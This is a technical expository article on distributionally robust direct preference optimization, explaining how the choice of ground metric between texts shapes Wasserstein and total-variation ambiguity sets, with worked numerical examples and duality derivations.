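# Wasserstein ambiguity sets for direct preference optimization, and the choice of distance between texts

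## Preference data, DPO and the Wasserstein distance

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between texts. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people or another model which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the language model to make the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older procedure that first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it.

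DPO takes its dataset as given, although the comparisons come from particular annotators at a particular time. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) note that preferences vary with region, demography, language and social trends, so a model that fits one population's choices may serve another badly. They therefore train against the worst dataset within a fixed distance of the collected one. One way to measure that distance is the Wasserstein distance, which adds up how much each record must change to turn one dataset into another. This requires choosing a distance between texts, and that choice determines which alternative datasets fall within the fixed distance.

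### A preference record and its loss

A preference record has a prompt, two responses and a label. For example, the prompt might be "Can I drink the tap water here?" and the responses "That is safe." and "I cannot say.", with a label of 1 if the annotator preferred the first response. Xu and colleagues write the record as $z = (s, a^1, a^2, y)$, where $y$ is the label. Rafailov and colleagues store the same information as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The four-part form is more convenient here because reversing a preference changes only the label.

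Both groups assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and an annotator prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(r(s,a^1) - r(s,a^2))$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under this model, two annotators can label the same pair differently without either making a mistake.

DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed copy of the model it started from, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each response it takes the log-ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability. The margin $m$ of a record is the difference between the two log-ratios, times a constant $\beta$:

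$$g(a) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad m = \beta\,[\,g(a^w) - g(a^l)\,], \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Here $g(a)$ is the log-ratio of a response $a$, $a^w$ is the preferred response and $a^l$ the rejected one. The placement of $\beta$ varies between papers. Xu and colleagues define a preference score $h$ without it, so their $\beta h$ is the margin $m$.

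Suppose training has doubled the probability of "That is safe." and halved that of "I cannot say." The log-ratios are 0.693 and −0.693, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.139. The loss is then 0.626, down from 0.693 before training, when every record has a margin of zero. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.139 and the loss 0.765. For any record, reversing the label raises the loss by exactly the margin $m$.

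The reference policy enters the formula through the objective DPO inherits from reinforcement learning from human feedback. That objective rewards good responses and subtracts a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The optimal policy has a closed form, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and leaves the margin. Rafailov and colleagues therefore describe the language model as an implicit reward model. The margin is the model's estimate of how much better the first response is, and $\sigma(m)$ is its estimate of how often annotators would prefer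 it.

Dividing by the reference also removes differences in probability that are unrelated to preference. A long answer has a far lower probability than a short one under any language model, and without the reference that gap would count in the loss as a difference in quality. The larger the constant $\beta$, the smaller the change in probabilities needed to produce a given margin. During training, each record's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

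### Training as a game against the data

Ordinary DPO averages the loss over the collected records. Distributionally robust optimization replaces that average with a worst case. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, write the general problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, a family of data distributions that the modeller considers possible. One can read this as a game, and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, trace it back to von Neumann's game theory. The learner commits to a model. An adversary looks at that model and picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ on which it does worst. The learner, knowing that this will happen, chooses the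 model whose worst case is least bad. "Adversary" is only a name for the inner maximization, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem, and nobody need be attacking anything. Xu and colleagues put the DPO loss into this scheme and call the Wasserstein version WDPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use the same framework against a different trouble, pairs whose ranking is wrong.

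The main modelling decision is the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. A common choice is a ball containing all distributions within a radius $\rho$ of the collected data. At radius zero, the ball contains only the data, and the problem reduces to ordinary DPO. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, argue that a good ambiguity set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the learner needlessly cautious. For preference data, the ball should therefore include datasets that other groups of users would have produced and exclude those that no group would produce.

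### Moving probability from one dataset to another

A dataset of $n$ records is a distribution that puts probability $1/n$ on each record. To turn one such distribution into another, picture both as piles of sand, as Kuhn and colleagues do, and write down how much sand goes from each spot in the first pile to each spot in the second. Such a plan is a coupling, $\gamma(z, z')$. Everything that leaves a record $z$ must add up to what was there, and everything that arrives at $z'$ must add up to what should be there. A ground metric $d(z, z')$ gives the cost of carrying one unit from $z$ to $z'$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

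$$W_p(P, Q) = \left(\min_{\gamma} \sum_{z, z'} \gamma(z, z')\, d(z, z')^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

For small datasets this is the classical transportation problem of linear programming, and one can solve it by hand.

Say the collected dataset has two records. Both have the tap-water prompt, both have "I cannot say." as the rejected response, and both have the label 1. In the first record the preferred response is "That is safe." and in the second, from another annotator, it is "Please avoid it." Now consider two other datasets of two records each, which differ from the collected one only in the preferred responses:

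- The reworded dataset has "That is unsafe." and "Please enjoy it." As before, one annotator favours drinking the water and the other favours a warning.
- The cautious dataset has "That is unsafe." and "Please avoid it." Both annotators now favour a warning.

Two ground metrics are enough for the comparison. The first counts the words that have to change. The second uses hand-set, illustrative distances of 0.2 for rewording the same advice and 5 for reversing it.

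| From | To | Words changed | Advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is safe." | "That is unsafe." | 1 | 5 |
| "That is safe." | "Please enjoy it." | 3 | 0.2 |
| "Please avoid it." | "That is unsafe." | 3 | 0.2 |
| "Please avoid it." | "Please enjoy it." | 1 | 5 |

For the reworded dataset and order $p = 1$, let $t$ be the probability moved from "That is safe." to "That is unsafe." Each record has probability ½, so the remaining $\tfrac12 - t$ moves from "That is safe." to "Please enjoy it." Each destination must also receive ½, so $\tfrac12 - t$ moves from "Please avoid it." to "That is unsafe." and $t$ moves from "Please avoid it." to "Please enjoy it." Every coupling therefore corresponds to one value of $t$ between 0 and ½. Under the word metric, the total cost is $2t \cdot 1 + (1 - 2t) \cdot 3 = 3 - 4t$, which has its minimum of 1 at $t = \tfrac12$. Under the advice metric, the total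 cost is $2t \cdot 5 + (1 - 2t) \cdot 0.2 = 0.2 + 9.6t$, which has its minimum of 0.2 at $t = 0$. The two metrics give different distances and opposite optimal plans, since "That is safe." is paired with "That is unsafe." under the word metric and with "Please enjoy it." under the advice metric.

For the cautious dataset, the optimal transport plan under both metrics leaves "Please avoid it." in place and changes "That is safe." to "That is unsafe." This moves half of the probability, so the distance is 0.5 under the word metric and 2.5 under the advice metric.

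| Dataset | $W_1$, words changed | $W_1$, advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With the word count, a ball of radius 0.75 contains the cautious dataset and excludes the reworded one. With the advice score, the reverse is true, although the data, the radius and the definition of the distance are the same. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point in general terms, noting that changing the ground cost changes the best plan, and so changes what counts as a good match.

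Only the cautious dataset records a change in what people want, and here the word count is the metric that includes it in the ball. It does so only because the two answers happen to have similar wording. "That is purple." is also one word away from "That is safe.", so the same ball contains a dataset in which an annotator prefers "That is purple."

When the datasets differ in size, the plan has to split the probability on individual records. Suppose the target has three records, "That is safe.", "Please avoid it." and "That is unsafe.", each with probability 1/3. Each of the two collected records keeps 1/3 and sends 1/6 to the third target record. If distance is the number of words changed, the first record contributes 1/6 and the second 3/6, for a total of 2/3.

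The order $p$ controls how heavily long moves count. With $p = 2$ the distance of each move is squared before averaging, so one move of three words counts as much as nine moves of one word. Gao and Kleywegt take the $p$-th root of the total, as the formula above does, while Xu and colleagues leave it out, which changes the result unless $p = 1$. With $p = 2$ and distance measured in words, the cautious dataset is 0.71 away with the root and 0.5 away without it, so the same radius can include it under one convention and exclude it under the other.

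### Reweighting records and moving them

The best-known alternative builds the ball from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If the adversary's distribution puts any probability on a record that the data lack, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. A KL adversary around a dataset can therefore only reweight the collected records. In the tap-water example, it could count "Please avoid it." for 70% and "That is safe." for 30%, at a divergence of 0.08, but it could not reach the cautious or the reworded dataset at any radius, because "That is unsafe." does not occur in the data. A Wasserstein adversary can create that record by moving probability to it, within the limit set by the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that when the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around a finite sample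 contains it with probability zero. Text is discrete, so the result does not apply literally, but hardly any record that a new group of users would produce matches a collected one word for word. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence lifts the restriction, but Gao and Kleywegt note that the adversary can then put some probability anywhere, and that the amount depends only on the radius and not on how extreme the new points are.

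Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the value of a ground metric with photographs. They summarize a true image, a low-contrast copy of it and a much too dark image by their histograms of grey levels. Measured from the copy, the dark image has a smaller KL divergence (2.33) than the true image (5.05), so any KL ball around the copy that contains the true image must also contain the dark one. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 from the copy is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one. The KL divergence compares histograms one grey level at a time and ignores that level 100 is nearer to 101 than to 200.

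That example works because grey levels are numbers from 0 to 255 whose differences roughly match what the eye sees. Prompts and responses are strings, which have no such scale, and the theory does little to narrow the choice of distance. Xu and colleagues' definition of the Wasserstein distance requires only a set of records "equipped with a metric d". Gao and Kleywegt's main theorem, which turns the adversary's search into a tractable problem, holds on any complete and separable metric space. Strings satisfy that condition under edit distance and many other metrics, including the one that sets the distance between any two different strings to 1, which at order 1 gives total variation. One can count changed tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compare numerical representations of meaning, or compare the rewards that some model assigns, and each option gives the adversary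 a different set of datasets to choose from.

Any usable ground metric also needs an explicit penalty, $\kappa$, for flipping a label. Reversing the label on the tap-water record changes none of its words, so a metric that only counted changed words would put the original and reversed records at distance zero, and the adversary could reverse every label in the dataset at radius zero. To set $\kappa$, someone has to decide how many changed words are equivalent to one reversed preference.

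## How the worst-case dataset is built

Xu and colleagues define WDPO by the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\,:\,W_p(P,\,P^o)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\,l(z;\theta)\,].$$

Here $l$ is the DPO loss of a preference record $z$, and $P^o$ is the distribution that produced the data. In practice the $n$ collected records stand in for $P^o$, each with probability $1/n$. The maximum is over all distributions on prompts, response pairs and labels within distance $\rho$ of $P^o$, so the adversary may change the prompt, either response or the label. Xu and colleagues don't specify the metric $d$ between records, so their theorems cover distances based on word counts as well as distances based on meaning, as long as the set of records is bounded.

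The loss depends on a record only through its margin, so the adversary gains most from records with very negative margins. At the start of training, it can gain nothing under any metric because the model still equals the reference policy and every record has a loss of 0.693. Once training has shifted some probabilities, the adversary can raise the loss by putting in preferred responses that have become less probable or rejected responses that have become more probable. Suppose training has cut the probability of "Ask the hotel." by a factor of 20, a log-ratio of −3. If the adversary puts that answer in place of "That is safe." in the tap-water record, the margin falls from 0.139 to −0.231 and the loss rises from 0.626 to 0.815. The loss does not depend on whether any annotator would prefer "Ask the hotel.", so only the metric and the radius can keep such records out of the worst-case dataset.

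### Putting a price on distance

The adversary's problem ranges over all distributions on texts. Duality, a standard result from optimization, breaks it into one small problem per record.

Any candidate dataset comes from the collected one by a transport plan. Let $\gamma_i(z')$ be the share of record $i$'s probability that goes to $z'$, so that each record's shares sum to 1. The adversary maximizes the average loss

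$$\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{z'}\gamma_i(z')\,l(z') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i\sum_{z'}\gamma_i(z')\,d(z_i,z')^p\le\rho^p.$$

The budget is $\rho^p$ because $W_p$ here includes the $p$-th root. Xu and colleagues also use $\rho^p$ in their dual, although they define the distance without the root.

The budget is the only thing that ties the records together. To untie them, replace it with a price $\eta \ge 0$, the dual multiplier, for each unit of transport. Any plan within the budget then satisfies

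$$\begin{aligned}
\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{z'}\gamma_i(z')\,l(z') &\le \eta\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{z'}\gamma_i(z')\,\big[\,l(z')-\eta\,d(z_i,z')^p\,\big]\\
&\le \eta\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_i\,\sup_{z'}\,\big[\,l(z')-\eta\,d(z_i,z')^p\,\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first step holds because it adds $\eta$ times the unused budget, which is never negative. The second holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derive the bound by essentially the same argument. The bound holds for every $\eta \ge 0$, so its lowest value over all such $\eta$ is also an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

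That lowest value is in fact equal to the worst-case loss. The shortest proof comes from Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the budget. It never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget leaves every old option open. It is also concave. If one dataset costs $b_1$ to reach and another costs $b_2$, an equal mixture of the two costs at most the average of $b_1$ and $b_2$ and has the average of their losses. A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that touch it from above. The line with slope $\eta$ meets the vertical axis at exactly the average of the record-by-record suprema, so taking the lowest line at budget $\rho^p$ recovers the curve:

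$$\max_{P\,:\,W_p(P,P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[l(z)]\;=\;\min_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\eta\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z'}\big[\,l(z')-\eta\,d(z_i,z')^p\,\big]\Big\},$$

where $P_n$ is the collected dataset. The argument also gives $\eta$ a meaning. It is the slope of the curve, the extra worst-case loss that one more unit of budget would buy.

Let $\Delta_i(z') = l(z') - l(z_i)$ be the loss gained by moving record $i$ to $z'$. The worst-case rise in average loss is the minimum over $\eta$ of $\eta\rho^p$ plus the average of $\sup_{z'}[\Delta_i(z') - \eta\,d(z_i,z')^p]$. Leaving a record in place contributes zero, so the adversary moves record $i$ only when $\Delta_i(z')$ exceeds $\eta\,d(z_i,z')^p$ for some $z'$, and it picks the $z'$ with the largest difference. If $\eta$ is too small, the average of $d(z_i,z')^p$ over the chosen moves exceeds the limit $\rho^p$, and if $\eta$ is too large,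 the average falls below it.

Gao and Kleywegt, and independently Blanchet and Murthy, proved versions of this duality in 2016. Gao and Kleywegt use costs that are powers of a metric, though they remark that many of their results hold even when the cost is not symmetric. Blanchet and Murthy allow any lower semicontinuous cost, and Zhang and colleagues allow any measurable one, including costs that are infinite for some moves. Infinite costs are useful for text because they can forbid certain changes. For example, a designer could forbid changes to the prompt but allow changes to the responses and the label. *TPO* (2026), a later robust version of DPO, guards in turn against shifts in labels, in prompts and in the weights of different groups. For label shifts, it holds the response pair fixed.

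Duality leaves a convex problem in the single number $\eta$, plus a separate search for each record. These searches are enormous for language, because the supremum ranges over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Fixing $\eta$ in advance would remove the outer minimization but not these searches. The usual method for such games, in which learner and adversary alternate gradient steps, is also hard to apply. Xu and colleagues point out that the data distribution has no parameters to adjust, and that they have no samples from the other distributions in the set. They train on an approximation instead.

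### What the worst case looks like

Gao and Kleywegt show that when a worst-case distribution exists around $n$ records, one exists on at most $n + 1$ points. In this distribution, each record either stays unchanged or moves entirely to a single new record, except that one record may split its probability between two destinations. This is because the adversary faces a linear program with only one constraint shared between records, and such a program has a solution with at most one fractional choice. The worst-case dataset therefore looks much like an edited copy of the original, with about one altered version of each record that the adversary found worth altering, rather than many paraphrases of each record.

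When the adversary splits a record's probability between two moves, both moves have the same surplus at the optimal price, and neither has to leave the record unchanged. Suppose a single record has two possible moves, one at distance 1 that gains 0.8 and one at distance 4 that gains 3.0, with $p = 1$ and a radius of 2. At a price of 0.733, both moves have a surplus (gain minus price times distance) of 0.067. The adversary sends two thirds of the probability to the near record and one third to the far one, which makes the average distance equal to the radius and raises the loss by 1.533. Lower prices favour longer moves. At 0.75 only the near move has a positive surplus, while at 0.70 the far move has a surplus of 0.2 and the near one 0.1. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, in general, the distance each record moves never increases as the price rises.

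A worst-case dataset may not exist when responses can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the metric counts token edits, $\beta = 0.1$, and each repetition of some filler token has a log-ratio of −0.5. Each copy added to a preferred response then lowers the margin by 0.05. As the response grows, the average increase in loss per added token approaches 0.05 but never reaches it. If no other move does better per token and $p = 1$, the adversary can always increase the expected loss by moving a smaller share of probability to a longer response, so no dataset attains the supremum. Gao and Kleywegt show the same phenomenon on the number line, using a loss that is flat near the data and then rises at the same rate as the transport cost.

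With $p = 2$ the penalty grows with the square of the extension's length and soon exceeds the gain in loss. If the multiplier on the squared length is 0.001 and the loss rises by the full 0.05 per token, the best extension is 25 tokens. Setting a maximum response length also ensures that a worst-case dataset exists, since only finitely many records remain, although that dataset may put a little probability on responses of the maximum length. Xu and colleagues avoid the issue by restricting their theory to log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(s,a))$ for a fixed feature vector $\psi(s,a)$ of norm at most 1 and a parameter vector $\theta$ of norm at most $B$. The loss then cannot exceed $\log(1 + e^{4\beta B})$, which is 2.13 for $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 5$.

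### Three records, two metrics

A dataset of three records shows how the Lagrange multiplier on the distance constraint selects moves, and how much the selection depends on the metric. Let $p = 1$ and the radius be 1. The radius limits the average distance over the three records, so the total distance can be at most 3. To keep the arithmetic short, each record has only one possible move.

| Record | Distance | Gain in loss | Gain per unit of distance |
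|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| C | 4 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The adversary uses the budget first where it raises the loss most per unit. Moving all of B takes 1 unit and raises the loss by 0.8. Moving all of C would take 4 units, but only 2 remain, so the adversary moves half of C, which adds 1.5. A stays unchanged. The total increase is 2.3, so the mean loss rises by 2.3/3 = 0.767. The worst-case dataset has four points: the original A and the altered B, with probability 1/3 each, and the original and altered C, with probability 1/6 each.

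The dual gives the same number at $\eta = 0.75$. There, the net gain is negative for A's move (1.0 − 1.5), 0.05 for B's and zero for C's, so the formula gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.05/3 = 0.767. Other values of $\eta$ give larger results, 0.800 at both $\eta = 0.70$ and $\eta = 0.80$ and 0.933 at $\eta = 0.50$, so 0.75 is the minimizer. It equals C's gain per unit because C is the record the adversary splits.

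If the adversary could not split records, it could move A and B together, for a rise of only 0.6. Gao and Kleywegt show that the difference shrinks if each record enters the dataset as several copies that can move separately. In this example, two copies of each record remove it. The budget for six records is 6, which is enough to move both copies of B and one copy of C, and the rise is again 0.767.

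Suppose the metric changes so that B's move has distance 4 and C's has distance 1, while the texts, the model and the gains in loss stay the same. Per unit of distance, C now gains 3.0, A gains 0.5 and B gains 0.2. The adversary moves all of C and A, which uses the budget of 3 exactly, and the mean loss rises by 4.0/3 = 1.333. Any $\eta$ between 0.2 and 0.5 attains the dual minimum. At $\eta = 0.5$, for example, the formula gives 0.5 + 2.5/3. The minimizing $\eta$ is no longer unique because no record is split. A slightly larger budget would add loss at B's rate of 0.2, and a slightly smaller one would reduce it at A's rate of 0.5.

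Under the original metric the learner has to prepare for an altered B and a half-altered C. Under the new one it has to prepare for an altered A and C, and B might as well be fixed. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified ground cost among the choices that decide whether a method based on optimal transport succeeds, and here it decides which records the model trains against. The effect depends on the radius:

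| Radius | Rise with B at 1, C at 4 | Rise with B at 4, C at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 1.333 |
| 5/3 | 1.267 | 1.467 |
| 7/3 | 1.600 | 1.600 |

At a radius of 7/3, the adversary can make all three moves under either metric, so the choice of metric no longer matters. In this example the metric matters most when the radius is small, and a designer who wants to avoid needless caution would choose a small radius.

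### A condition that limits the metric

The metric is less free than the phrase "a metric $d$" suggests. To prove that the robust model's parameters can be estimated from data, with an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, Xu and colleagues assume that the data cover the features well. Write $x = \psi(s,a^1) - \psi(s,a^2)$ for the difference between the features of the two responses. The assumption is that some $\lambda > 0$ satisfies

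$$\Sigma_P=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\,x\,x^\top\big]\succeq\lambda I\qquad\text{for every } P \text{ in the ambiguity set.}$$

Along every direction in feature space, the mean squared difference between the two responses is at least a fixed positive amount. If the two responses in a pair have the same features, then $x = 0$ and the margin is zero for all parameter values, so the pair carries no information about the parameters.

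Xu and colleagues call this a standard condition on data coverage, and for a single distribution it is. Here it is more demanding because it must hold for every $P$ in the ambiguity set. The adversary can make the two responses in any record identical by copying one over the other. If the radius is large enough to do this to every record, the set contains a distribution with $\Sigma_P = 0$, and no positive $\lambda$ satisfies the condition. In both tap-water records, the preferred and rejected responses differ in all three words. So if distance is the number of changed words and $p = 1$, the assumption fails at any radius of 3 or more. With the metric that puts every two different records at distance 1, it fails at a radius of 1.

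If every record must move a distance $D$ for its pair to become identical, a radius $\rho < D$ at $p = 1$ lets the adversary do this to a share $\rho/D$ of the probability, which multiplies $\Sigma_P$ by $1 - \rho/D$. At a radius of 0.75 in the tap-water data, $\lambda$ can be at most three quarters of what the data alone would allow. Xu and colleagues' bound on the squared parameter error has $\lambda$ in its denominator, so the guarantee weakens as the radius grows and disappears when $\rho$ reaches $D$.

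The limit on the radius is often tighter, because the adversary only has to erase the differences within pairs along one feature direction. Suppose there are two features, one for how cautious a response is and one for how long it is, and two records with feature differences (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.1). Under Euclidean distance between feature vectors, making the two responses in each pair identical takes a radius of 1.01. Equalizing only their lengths takes 0.15, which already gives $\Sigma_P$ a zero eigenvalue. If the paired responses in a preference dataset are near-copies, differing for instance by one corrected fact, the radius can only be small under any metric that counts edits.

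The adversary would rarely choose identical pairs, because their loss is 0.693 and a record with a negative margin has a higher loss. This matters because the convexity argument of Xu and colleagues still works if coverage holds for just one worst-case distribution at each value of $\theta$, rather than for the whole set. But large radii break even this weaker condition. When the radius is large enough for every record to move anywhere, the worst-case dataset puts all its probability on the record with the highest loss. If there is only one such record, $\Sigma_P$ comes from a single vector $x$, and with two or more features it again has a zero eigenvalue.

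The label $y$ does not appear in $\Sigma_P$. An adversary that can only reverse labels does not change the prompts or response pairs, so the coverage of the data stays the same at every radius.

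## Which parts of a preference record may move

A designer can set separate distances for changes to the prompt, the responses and the label of a record, and an infinite distance keeps that part as collected. Published robust versions of DPO differ mainly in which parts they allow to change. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimization models, the kind of ambiguity set matters as well as its radius, because the set defines the shift that robust DPO protects against.

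### A price for each part

For two records $z=(s,a^1,a^2,y)$ and $z'=(s',b^1,b^2,y')$, the split cost is

$$d(z,z')=c_S(s,s')+c_A(a^1,b^1)+c_A(a^2,b^2)+\kappa\,\mathbf 1[y\neq y'].$$

Here $c_S$ is a distance between prompts, $c_A$ is a distance between responses, and the last term adds the label-flip cost $\kappa$ when the labels differ. The form comes from work on classification. In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) set the cost of moving a feature vector to $\|x-x'\|$ and the cost of changing a label to $\kappa|y-y'|/2$. Labels are either +1 or −1, so a flip costs $\kappa$. They interpret $\kappa$ as the modeller's trust in the training labels. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the same cost without the factor of one half, so a flip costs $2\kappa$.

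The adversary can only flip labels if every text change has infinite distance, and it can only change texts if $\kappa$ is infinite. Fixing part of the record also shrinks the ball. If the responses cannot change, every dataset in the ball uses response pairs that the developers already collected, so the ball excludes new annotators' judgments of new answers, however large its radius.

Setting $\kappa=\infty$ is a strong assumption. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* recommends it when the decision maker is not interested in mislabelling. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues argue that it expresses the belief that the features determine the label and that the label is measured exactly, which they consider untenable in most applications. For preference data, the Bradley-Terry model contradicts this belief, since it allows the same pair to receive either label.

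Xu and colleagues put one ball around the whole record in WDPO, so a single radius limits every kind of change. Suppose that $p=1$, that changing one word adds 1 to the distance between two records, and that flipping the preference adds 10. If two populations see the same prompts and responses but their preference probabilities differ by 0.3 on average, the distance between them is at most 3. A radius of 3 therefore covers this difference, but it also admits any dataset made by changing three words in every record. In the tap-water example, the entire preferred response is three words long, so a radius chosen to cover a moderate change in preferences also lets the adversary replace every such response with any other of the same length.

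### The same price for every change

The bluntest ground metric charges 1 for any change to a record, so a misplaced comma costs as much as a new prompt with two new responses. The cheapest plan between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ then leaves as much probability in place as it can, which at each record is the smaller of $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$, and moves the rest at a cost of 1 per unit:

$$W_1(P,Q)=1-\sum_z\min\{P(z),Q(z)\}=\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)|.$$

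This is the total variation distance, by a standard identity. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) notes that any finer distance between categories such as male and female can be artificial, which is a reason to prefer total variation. With this distance, the radius is a share of the data.

*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) has the worst case in closed form. With radius $\rho$ it is

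$$\rho\,\sup\ell+(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}$, the conditional value-at-risk, is the mean loss over the worst share $1-\rho$ of the data. The adversary takes the share $\rho$ with the lowest losses and puts it on the highest loss it can reach. What it can reach depends on a distinction that Kuhn and colleagues draw. A restricted total variation set contains only distributions supported on the data, whereas an unrestricted one allows anything. For text the unrestricted set is close to useless, since the adversary can make any nonsense the preferred response for the price of fixing a typo. The restricted set corresponds to a ground metric that charges 1 for a move to another collected record and infinity for a move to anything else.

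Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply total variation to DPO. They write the objective over all distributions within $\rho$ of the training data, but their algorithm uses the restricted version. For each minibatch, it finds the record weights that raise the loss most while staying within $\rho$ of equal weights, then takes a gradient step with them. For example, three records with margins 2, 0.5 and −1 have losses of 0.127, 0.474 and 1.313. At $\rho=1/3$ the worst-case weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which raise the mean loss from 0.638 to 1.034. The third record, which the model currently gets wrong, now has twice its original weight, so if its label is a mistake, robust training fits that mistake more strongly.

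Mandal and colleagues say they aim for robustness to shifts in the prompts, but their weights apply to whole records, so a prompt can gain weight only together with its response pair and its label. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and scored it on two datasets outside the training distribution. On MT-Bench the score rose from 61.1 for ordinary DPO to 64.4 at $\rho=0.4$ and fell back to 62.5 at $\rho=1$, where the adversary may put all the weight on the worst record of the minibatch. On HHH-Alignment the score was 69.2 for ordinary DPO, 70.6 at the best radius and 64.5 at $\rho=1$. Training against this adversary, which never produces a new text, thus gave modest gains. Mandal and colleagues conclude that a distance designed specifically for text would be an interesting next step, but they leave open how to devise one.

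### Separate balls for groups, prompts and labels

*TPO* splits the budget as well as the transport cost. It divides the data into groups and factors each group's distribution into a distribution over prompts, a distribution over response pairs given the prompt, and a distribution over labels given both. The group proportions, prompts and labels each have their own ambiguity ball, but the response pairs have none.

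For group weights, TPO sets the transport cost between any two groups to 1, on the grounds that groups have no natural geometry, so the ball is a total variation ball. If two groups make up 70% and 30% of the data and the radius is 0.1, the adversary can raise the smaller group to 40%, and does so if that group has the higher loss. For prompts, the transport cost is half the squared distance between their embeddings, or infinite if the response pair changes. For labels, each prompt and response pair has its own ball, in which a flip has a transport cost of 1.

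The three budgets are separate, so an adversary that leaves the prompts alone cannot use the prompt budget to flip more labels. This avoids the problem with the radius of 3 above, where the adversary could use a budget meant for preferences to rewrite answers.

TPO freezes the responses because the pairs in an offline preference dataset do not change. But users of the finished model judge the answers it writes, and these differ from the collected ones because training has changed the model.

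### Flipping labels pair by pair

Since a reversed label raises a record's loss by its margin $m$, an adversary that may flip up to a share $r$ of one record's label probability flips the full share when $m$ is positive and nothing when $m$ is negative. TPO's worst-case loss for the record is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+r\max(m,0).$$

Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, even if only slightly. With the extra term the slope for positive $m$ is $r-1/(1+e^m)$, which is zero at

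$$m^\ast=\log\frac{1-r}{r}\qquad(0<r<\tfrac12).$$

The best margin is 2.94 at $r=0.05$, 4.60 at $r=0.01$ and 5.29 at $r=0.005$, the three nonzero radii in TPO's language-model runs on general benchmarks. When $r \ge 1/2$, the best margin is zero, so the model should prefer neither response.

For a positive margin, the robust loss equals $(1-r)$ times the loss with the recorded label plus $r$ times the loss with the opposite one. This is label smoothing, and a radius of $r=0.05$ corresponds to training on a label of 0.95 in place of 1. It assumes that one annotator in twenty would have chosen the other response, whatever the pair. The loss is then smallest at a margin of 2.94, which longer responses reach with a smaller change per token. With $\beta=0.1$, that margin needs a log-ratio difference of 29.4. Two responses of 100 tokens reach it if the log-ratio of the preferred one rises by 0.147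 per token and that of the rejected one falls by as much. The same change per token on a pair of three-token responses gives a margin of 0.088.

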